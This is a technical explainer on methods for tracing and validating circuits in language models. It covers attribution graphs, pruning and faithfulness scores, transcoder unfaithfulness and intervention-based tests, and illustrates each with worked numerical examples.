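He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute for an attention layer, called Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa imitates the layer with many small, rarely active heads. They designed it for cases where one function is spread over several of the original heads. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the circuit that continues repeated text. They found little else, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities.

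Researchers have since applied the method to a larger model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits the work to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graphs have nodes for both transcoder features and Lorsa heads, and for each head a reader can see which pairs of features made it attend to a position. But Lorsa is itself a post-hoc approximation, so the attention layers now add reconstruction error too. Similar errors caused problems for Kamath and colleagues, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters is a fairly small test of whether Lorsa avoids those problems.

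A researcher can also change the model's attention instead of imitating it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of an edge's strength took, on average, 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the ordinary one. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model rather than the ordinary one.

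### Open tools and recent uses

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the software that Hanna and colleagues describe. Their paper covers models with up to 14 billion parameters. The documentation for a later release of *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Anyone can make graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code.

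In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the software to study whether the Qwen3 models prepare for a word before writing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. The graphs contained features for "accountant" that were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an". The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features work partly through "say a/an" features, which is consistent with the graph.

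In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images. Gemma 3 4B turns each picture into 256 tokens, which they treated as additional inputs to the graph. Features that respond to image tokens are hard to label because there is no text to read. They used attention maps from the image encoder to find the relevant parts of each picture, and people then grouped the features by hand.

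A graph can also end at something other than a token's logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to detect a concept. The graph then explains what makes the concept detectable on that prompt. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a neuron graph for signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B. The graph covers a short prompt on which the model can show distress, and its inputs include a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations. Claude Haiku selected the neurons related to apology or distress from those downstream of this vector. Because of this selection, the graph can confirm that such neurons respond to the vector, but not how much of the vector's effect runs through them.

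## Prune the graph and count what is lost

An attribution graph can have millions of edges for a short prompt. A graph of attention heads and MLP layers is much smaller but still too big to read. In GPT-2 Small, it has 32,491 edges if we connect each component to all earlier ones and count a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Researchers remove most of the edges and then measure how much of the behaviour remains. For graphs of heads and layers, they run the model with the removed edges disabled. For attribution graphs, they usually calculate a score from the edge weights alone, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the same thing for both kinds of graph.

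### Remove edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the best-known automatic method for heads and layers, ACDC. Each prompt needs a partner with a different right answer, such as the same sentence with other names. As Sawant and Krejčí explain, the method starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it does the following:

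1. It replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from the partner prompt.
2. It measures how far the model's output moves, usually by KL divergence or logit difference.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand. It also outlined a new circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict gendered pronouns.

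The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If 1,000 removals each raise the KL divergence by 0.001, the total increase is 1. The method is also slow because it runs the model once for every edge.

### Estimate the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects of all the edges together. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the formula for an edge from component u to component v:

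estimated effect = (u's output on the partner prompt − u's output on the original) · (gradient of M at v's input).

Here M is the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two values. Suppose an edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner, and M is ReLU(x − 1), where x is the value on the edge. Replacing the value lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate is −2. The integrated gradients method reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the new estimate is −1.2.

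Another error comes from adding an edge's scores over all token positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops out of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", once with this cancellation and once without. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. On another task, scoring each position separately gave similarly faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

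### Choose what replaces a removed part

Later components always need some input, so a researcher who removes a head has to replace its output with another value. If a head outputs 10 on the original prompt, for example, the researcher could replace that with 8, its average output over similar prompts, or with 5, its output on the partner prompt.

| Replacement | Head's new output | Change |
|---|---|---|
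| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Average over similar prompts | 8 | −2 |
| Value on the partner prompt | 5 | −5 |

Much of the original 10 may be information that all the prompts share, for example that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero deletes this information, while the other two replacements mostly keep it. Zero may also be a value the head never produces, which can put the later layers in an unusual state. An average can have the same problem, since a head that always outputs either 1 or −1 may have an average of 0.

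Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this choice can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information about token positions, which is the same on every prompt. Setting the edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under the first test. The ACDC paper had counted such edges as part of the correct answer, while its search methods mainly used values from other prompts, so the methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct answer and to search for it, all three methods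 they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested the 26-head circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", which had originally scored 87%. The original researchers had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Replacing edges instead gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they replaced edges at specific token positions, which matches the original claim most closely. This means the removed edges, on balance, worked against the right answer, so the circuit left out part of what the model does. Scores fell when they used values from other prompts instead of averages, or replaced edges at every token position.

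The score even depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we first calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. Although the circuit matched the model on average, its scores on individual prompts varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

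### Newer benchmark results

The shared benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removes some of this freedom. It fixes the prompts, the prompt each is paired with, and the replacement values, and it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its scores is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so a perfect score is 0. Randomly chosen edges score about 0.7.

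Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, the plain version scored 0.03 (lower is better) with values from partner prompts, 0.29 with average values, and 0.30 with constants trained to do as little harm as possible. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because their final test also used partner prompts, so the result doesn't show that partner prompts are the best choice in general.

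Estimating each edge's effect sometimes gave a better circuit than measuring it exactly. For the language model Qwen 2.5 0.5B, exact measurement scored 0.49 on the same task, while the averaged gradients scored 0.02 or lower (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the exact method is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. Circuits were also worse on harder tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best score was 0.01 on the "Mary" task but 0.18 on difficult science questions.

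These scores barely reflect performance on circuits small enough to read. The average weights every percentage point of edges equally, so circuits with at most 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 Small) get a hundredth of the weight. A method could fail completely at those sizes and still score about 0.01.

Teams competed on the benchmark later in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components whose measured effects were unstable both worked particularly well.

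### Backup parts

Removing parts one at a time can miss an important part if another part can compensate for its loss. Suppose a component outputs min(1, A₁ + A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner. Replacing either one with its value from the partner prompt leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
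| A₁ | 1 |
| A₂ | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

If we test each part separately against the full model, neither seems to matter, but a circuit that omits both fails. Gradients give the same wrong answer because the function is flat where A₁ + A₂ = 2. ACDC does a little better because it keeps earlier removals in place as it tests the remaining parts. It removes whichever part it tests first, then keeps the other because the circuit fails without it. The resulting circuit works, but it omits the backup, and which part it keeps depends on the order of testing.

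Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. To fix the problem, they also run the search in the opposite direction, starting from the partner prompt and restoring the original values one at a time. In our example, restoring either part raises the output from 0 to 1, so this search finds both. But it fails when a component needs both parts, as in ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1), because restoring only one has no effect. They therefore combine the two searches, classing edges that only the second search finds as OR gates and edges that only the first finds as AND gates.

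They checked this classification on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small by deleting one or two edges into the same component. Deleting one edge from an OR gate had little effect, as they expected. But the classification works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, it contains extra edges that the other search didn't reach, and some of these get the wrong label.

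A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it leaves out backups. With only one part from each OR gate, it can reproduce the model's output perfectly. But disabling those parts in the full model may barely change the behaviour, because the backups can still produce it. The name mover heads in the "Mary" circuit have backups of this kind.

### Measure influence in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs already have edge weights, so researchers can prune them without running the model again. The simplest rule is to drop every edge with a weight close to zero. Yang and colleagues did this for their image model before experts picked out the final circuit. But an edge with a weight of 0.1 supplies half of the input to a feature that receives 0.2 in total, and almost none of the input to a feature that receives 50. The edge's importance also depends on whether that feature affects the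 output.

Ameisen and colleagues take both into account. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. Each node's incoming shares then add up to 1. Let S be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence matrix is

S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. S contains the direct effects, S² the paths with two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all the paths between them. If the graph ends at several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average over them, weighted by probability.

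The following small graph has one token, two features (A and B) and some error nodes.

| Target | Share from A | Share from B | Share from the token | Share from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A's influence on the output is 0.6, and B's is 0.2. The token acts through both features, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The errors act directly and through A, so their influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

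### The replacement and completeness scores

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define the two usual scores in words. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input tokens entirely through features. In our graph it is 0.50, because half of the influence starts at the token and the other half starts at error nodes.

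The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that come from features or tokens instead of errors. Each target counts in proportion to its influence, and the output counts as 1:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 1.3 / 1.8 = 0.72.

The scores differ because completeness treats the whole edge from A to the output as explained, although half of A's own input is error. (This completeness has nothing to do with the inclusion of backup parts, which researchers who study heads and layers also call completeness.)

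Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They used two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness score, but much less of the per-layer graph's influence can be traced back to the prompt. Its longer paths are a likely reason. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. A completeness score doesn't reflect path length, so a reader also needs to know how long the paths are.

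Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for their transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts are different, so we can't conclude that the transcoders are better.

Both scores also use absolute values, so they don't show when positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose features contribute 5 and −5 to a logit, and an error node contributes 1. The features cancel, so the net value of 1 comes entirely from the error node, yet the features make up 10/11, or 91%, of the total in absolute value. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains 61% of the model's preference for "telephone".

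### What pruning costs

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%. They chose these cutoffs, which they call arbitrary, by hand to make the graphs manageable. Pruning typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges, and it lowers completeness by about 20%. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

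When a pruned graph is scored, the removed nodes count as errors. If we remove B from our small graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from A and 0.4 from errors. The replacement score falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and completeness falls from 0.72 to (0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 = 0.56. B had less influence than A, but it was the only feature whose input was fully explained.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four sizes.

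| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 of the 236 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. This makes a strong case for cutting the graph to 137 nodes. Below that, each node removed takes away more of the explanation, and even 27 nodes are a lot to fit into one diagram.

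People therefore cut the graph down further by hand, which can take about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo score such a selection for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, where the pruned graph has 1,182 features. Human annotators kept 21 of these in five groups. Their diagram has a completeness of 0.70, so the 21 features account for most of one another's input, but its replacement score is 0.30, so less than a third of the influence runs from the prompt to the answer entirely through them. An automatic method that sorts features by their responses to related prompts keeps 458 in eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

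### A graph made of error nodes

Sometimes there is little to prune because the transcoders captured almost none of the computation. In the graph for the scrambled malware request, features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues think that the prompt was too unlike ordinary text for the transcoder to predict the MLP outputs well. This is a serious limitation for using circuits to study attempts to get around a model's safety training, because such prompts are often deliberately strange. Keeping more nodes wouldn't help, since an error node has no inputs to follow. An average score might not reveal the problem, because a graph can have well-explained features near the output and still contain nothing that connects them to the part of the prompt that matters.

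### What a published diagram leaves out

Someone who has to judge a circuit diagram should check for the following omissions:

- Nodes and edges below the cutoff. The paper should give the cutoff and the scores after pruning. For long prompts, the software may never have computed the less influential nodes at all.
- Parts that the researchers removed by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their final diagrams, because they often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem". A score for the pruned graph doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.
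- Error nodes. If a diagram has none, the researchers have probably hidden them, since no transcoder is perfect.
- The reasons why attention heads attended where they did, which the completeness and replacement scores don't measure.
- Features that were inactive on the prompt, including any that another feature suppressed.
- Backup parts. A diagram of heads is likely to omit some unless the researchers removed parts in combination or also searched by restoring them.
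- Whatever the replacement values kept. If the researchers used averages or values from similar prompts, the circuit may depend on information that all those prompts share. Some studies also leave every MLP layer running.
- Differences within a group. One box may stand for several features that do different things elsewhere. A group labelled "Michael Jordan" included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".
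- Prompts on which the circuit fails. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and an average score over many prompts can hide large errors in both directions.

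## Test the graph by intervening on the original network

A pruned graph can score highly and still describe the transcoder instead of the network. Error nodes make the graph's values match the network's on one prompt, and completeness only measures how much of the input to each node comes from features. To test whether the network works the way the graph describes, a researcher has to change something inside the network and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

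### Why a low error is not enough

Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of x, but x is always positive in the training data. A substitute that outputs x has zero training error.

| x | Layer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |

An intervention could reveal the difference between the layer and its substitute, but more data of the same kind would not. If suppressing an earlier feature moves x from 2 to −1, the layer's output falls to 1, while the substitute's falls to −1.

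Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a substitute's responses to interventions match the original network's. They concede that even a cross-layer transcoder with no training error might have learned a different function from the model's. They hope to limit the problem by training the transcoder on varied text to match every layer's output, not just the final layer's.

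Matching the original network at every layer rules out many alternative mechanisms. Different sorting algorithms can return the same list, but if they also had to hold the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm, as Olah notes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). He still thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated the risk of getting the mechanism wrong when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A poor choice of features in an SAE mostly makes its description of the activations hard to use, but a transcoder also describes how a layer computes its output, and that description can be false.

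### A toy model of unfaithfulness

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder goes wrong in this way, and asks readers to treat it as preliminary. The layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each number in the data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the right neurons.

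He then repeated one example, p, which has 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that is active on p and outputs p, although the layer has no such component.

This extra feature pays off because training rewards sparsity. The layer's own method needs three active neurons for p, one for each 1, while the extra feature handles p alone. With weights chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, its output is

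p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

At p, the ReLU returns 1, so the output is exactly right. If x₁ falls to 0.8, the first three outputs of the real layer are 0.8, 1 and 1, but this feature gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. In the real layer, the second output never depends on the first input.

Olah found that these features need both a repeated example and pressure towards sparsity, and that the product of the two determined how strongly they formed. Both conditions are realistic for language models, since large text datasets contain many repeated passages. But a language model probably memorises some of those passages itself, and a transcoder should then have features for them. So a feature that responds to one particular passage doesn't show that the transcoder is unfaithful.

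### Match the slopes as well as the outputs

The extra feature gives the right output at p but the wrong slopes. In the real layer, each of the first three outputs changes only with its own input, whereas in the substitute each changes with all three. The Jacobians for these three inputs and outputs are as follows.

| | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Slope for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, first output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
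| Layer, second output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer, third output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitute, every output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared differences between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Here six slopes are each wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing a full Jacobian for a large layer would take far too much compute. Multiplying both matrices by a random vector v and taking the squared length of the difference between the results takes less, and gives the same penalty on average. If each of the three entries of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared length is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages 6.

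In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the feature for p, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah also gives two reasons for caution. A transcoder might match the Jacobian misleadingly by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which can produce steep slopes while barely being active. And if the model uses superposition, an exact match may be undesirable. A feature spread over ten neurons should produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones from other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten components would also copy the interference.

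The penalty also wouldn't help with the first example. The slopes of x and |x| are both 1 wherever x is positive, so the substitute would match the layer's Jacobian on every training input. Matching slopes extends the comparison only to inputs very close to the data.

In 2026, Sawant and Krejčí still described Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. Other researchers have used the Jacobian to measure how faithful ordinary transcoders are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a poor match outside the features that copy neurons. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders for Anthropic's 18-layer model got larger.

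Sparsity may be part of the reason. Each active feature reads one direction and writes one vector, so it contributes a matrix of rank one to the Jacobian. Fifty active features therefore can't reproduce a matrix of rank greater than fifty. In the toy model, the layer's Jacobian at p has rank three, and the memorising feature contributes a matrix of rank one.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried replacing features with small matrices that switch on and off. Each active matrix transforms the whole input, so a few can supply many pieces. Their Jacobians matched the layer's much better than a transcoder's did with the same number of active parts. But the matrices don't write fixed vectors, so researchers need separate SAEs to supply the graph's nodes, and the resulting graphs are more unwieldy. The team also couldn't interpret some of the matrices' roles.

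It is hard to say how bad a low Jacobian match is, because if Olah is right about superposition, some of the missing pieces are interference that a good explanation should leave out. The practical question is whether the graph predicts the effects of the larger changes that researchers actually make.

### How to run the test

The original network has no transcoder features, so a researcher has to translate between the two. Ameisen and colleagues do it in four steps:

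1. They choose a feature or group of features and predict from the graph which later features, and which next tokens, will change.
2. They run the original model and record its attention weights and MLP outputs. To change a feature's activation from 4 to −4, they add −8 times its decoder vectors to the recorded MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers.
3. They run the original model onwards from the last layer of that range, with the attention weights fixed at the recorded values.
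4. They use the transcoder's encoders to read the later features from the residual stream, and compare these readings and the logits with the prediction.

Inside the chosen range, the MLP layers do not respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching and use it to avoid counting an effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's. If they changed both outputs and also let layer 3 respond to the change in layer 2, layer 3's output would change too much.

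The choice of range affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the logit for "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs stay at the recorded values, and most of the effect disappears.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a detailed prediction. It has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer, so suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 should disrupt the last digit but not the size. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the features on the last-digit path weakened, the others stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The test supports the separation between last digit and size better than it supports any account of how the last-digit path works. The model might have answered 98 because it added the remaining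 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would predict.

Suppose the graph has a path from feature A to feature B to feature C, and the experiment suppresses A. B is almost certain to fall. The edge from A to B is the effect of A's decoder vectors on B's encoder, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The experiment changes those same vectors, keeps the attention frozen, and reads B with the same encoder. Ameisen and colleagues say that the drop in B comes "for free". The real test is whether C falls too, because the change in B can reach C only if the original MLP layers transmit it.

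A failed prediction about the output is also hard to interpret, because a backup mechanism may compensate for whatever the researcher suppressed. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues don't require a mechanism to be necessary for the output. They check whether the perturbation has the effects the graph predicts, including effects on other features.

### How well the graphs predict the results

Ameisen and colleagues also tested many predictions across 20 prompts. They removed each feature in a prompt's graph, one at a time, over three consecutive layers starting with the feature's own, and recorded the relative change in every later feature. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the effects perfectly and 0 that their ranking was no better than chance. The influence scores also predicted effects on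 the output better than activations or direct edges did.

This is good evidence that an influential feature usually matters in the real model, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. A rank correlation ignores how large the effects are, and the influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used absolute values. A pair of features could therefore count as a success even if the graph showed the first weakening the second and the first actually strengthened it. Some of the pairs also have direct edges, for which the method almost guarantees agreement.

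In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then subtracted each model's normal activations to get the net effect on its internal state. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, suppose the original's activations change by (1, 0) and the replacement predicts (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The prediction points in roughly the right direction, but the error is 63% as long as the true effect.

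Agreement gets much worse over further layers. The direction of the predicted effect drifts gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate, particularly with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors are the cause. If a change doubles the stream from (3, 4) to (6, 8), real normalisation divides by the new length, 10, and still returns (0.6, 0.8). The local replacement model divides by the old length, 5, and returns (1.2, 1.6). The excess then passes to the next layer, where the same thing can happen again.

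A larger transcoder had a lower reconstruction error than a smaller one but predicted direction only about as well, with signs of being slightly worse. So a researcher can't assume that the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error will give the most faithful graph. The experiment also froze attention in both models, so it left out any disagreement caused by changes in where the heads attend.

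### Why individual case studies look better

These results seem at odds with the many individual interventions that worked as Ameisen and colleagues expected. One reason is that, as they acknowledge, their usual checks are coarse. They normally change a whole group of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the right direction. If a group of six features falls by half in total, the check succeeds even if two of the six rose.

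They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Searching is reasonable because constrained patching can hide a real effect when the range is too long, but the largest of several measurements tends to exaggerate the effect. For example, if a feature has no real influence and its measured effects on a logit at four layers are 1%, −2%, 0% and −5%, choosing the strongest suppression gives −5%.

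Researchers also choose how strongly to intervene. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group of features, which promotes A as the second letter, by −1 had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. They suspect they have to push harder because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but a large negative activation can also put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

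A stricter check would fix the intervention's layers and strength in advance and predict the size of each effect as well as its direction. It would also include features that the graph predicts won't change. Ameisen and colleagues did something like this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the graph has separate paths for the person and for the word "sport". Suppressing either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path.

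### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can mislead in a way that is hard to see from its graph. For the Copenhagen prompt, the graph had shorter paths partly because it left out the chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. This omission matters only if the network really has that chain.

Suppose it does, in a simplified form. After layer 1, a Copenhagen signal has strength 4. Layer 2 turns it into a Denmark signal half as strong, and layer 3 writes three times the Denmark signal back to the stream, for an output of 6. A single cross-layer feature can read the Copenhagen signal at the start and supply both the layer 2 output of 2 and the layer 3 output of 6. It reproduces both outputs exactly, whatever the strength of the Copenhagen signal.

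| Intervention | Layer 3 output in the network | Layer 3 output in the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Suppress Copenhagen after layer 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress Denmark after layer 2 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last intervention reveals the missing step. Someone working from the cross-layer graph has little reason to try it, because the graph has no path from Denmark to layer 3.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of failure in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it favours one feature that writes to many layers over several features.

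Per-layer transcoders produce longer graphs, and a chain of seven features is complete only if all seven transcoders have learned the right feature. If each has a 90% chance of having done so, the chain is complete only 48% of the time. In the perturbation experiment, per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of effects about as well as cross-layer ones. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that. Neither design is clearly better on these averages, so it makes sense to trace an important prompt with both and intervene on any step that appears in only one graph.

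### Require every step to match

Most of these tests check selected parts of a graph. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions that a whole interpretation would have to satisfy. It borrows from program analysis, where researchers approximate what a program does to make it easier to reason about. In this framework, the interpretation is a program divided into the same number of steps as the network. The framework requires one kind of translation that turns the network's activations into meaningful symbols, such as "the state is Texas", and another that turns symbols back into activations.

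Palumbo and colleagues then state four axioms. Each must hold at every step for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a chosen distribution.

| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The interpretation, from the input to step i | The network's translated activations after step i |
| Component equivalence | Only step i of the interpretation, starting from the network's translated activations | The network's translated activations after step i |
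| Prefix replaceability | The interpretation up to step i, then the rest of the network | The network's final output |
| Component replaceability | The network, with only step i replaced by the interpretation's | The network's final output |

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can accumulate. Suppose an interpretation has 20 steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. In the worst case, the errors fall on different inputs, so at least one step is wrong on every input.

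Palumbo and colleagues argue that earlier standards leave gaps. They cite a 2023 analysis of a small model trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), which tested individual steps but not whether the steps still worked when chained together. Two frameworks for testing interpretations, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, mainly compare final outputs, so they can accept an interpretation that gets the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps.

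The axioms are fairly easy to check once an interpretation exists. The researcher runs a set of test inputs and counts the violations. If 300 inputs produce no violations, the method that Palumbo and colleagues use for confidence intervals gives a 95% interval for ε from 0 to about 1.2%.

Getting an interpretation into this form takes far more work. For the Dallas circuit, a researcher would have to write a program that maps a city to its state and the state to its capital. They would also need a way to read the state from the activations and to write in a different one. To test prefix replaceability, they could take several hundred cities, write the state computed by the program into the activations, and run the rest of the network. The final answers would have to match the original network's, including its mistakes. The researcher couldn't use error nodes to close the gap, because those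 contain values recorded from the network on a single prompt.

Current transcoders are far from this. The replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the network on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy tokens. That roughly corresponds to replaceability with an ε of 0.5, and the replacement model still used the network's own attention layers.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to two much smaller models: the modular addition model and one they trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They concluded that the second model's first layers identify the clauses and its later layers evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables. A small network can do this because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. Studying the attention patterns wasn't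 enough to interpret the final block, so they had to fit decision trees to its behaviour. They report evidence that both interpretations satisfy the axioms.

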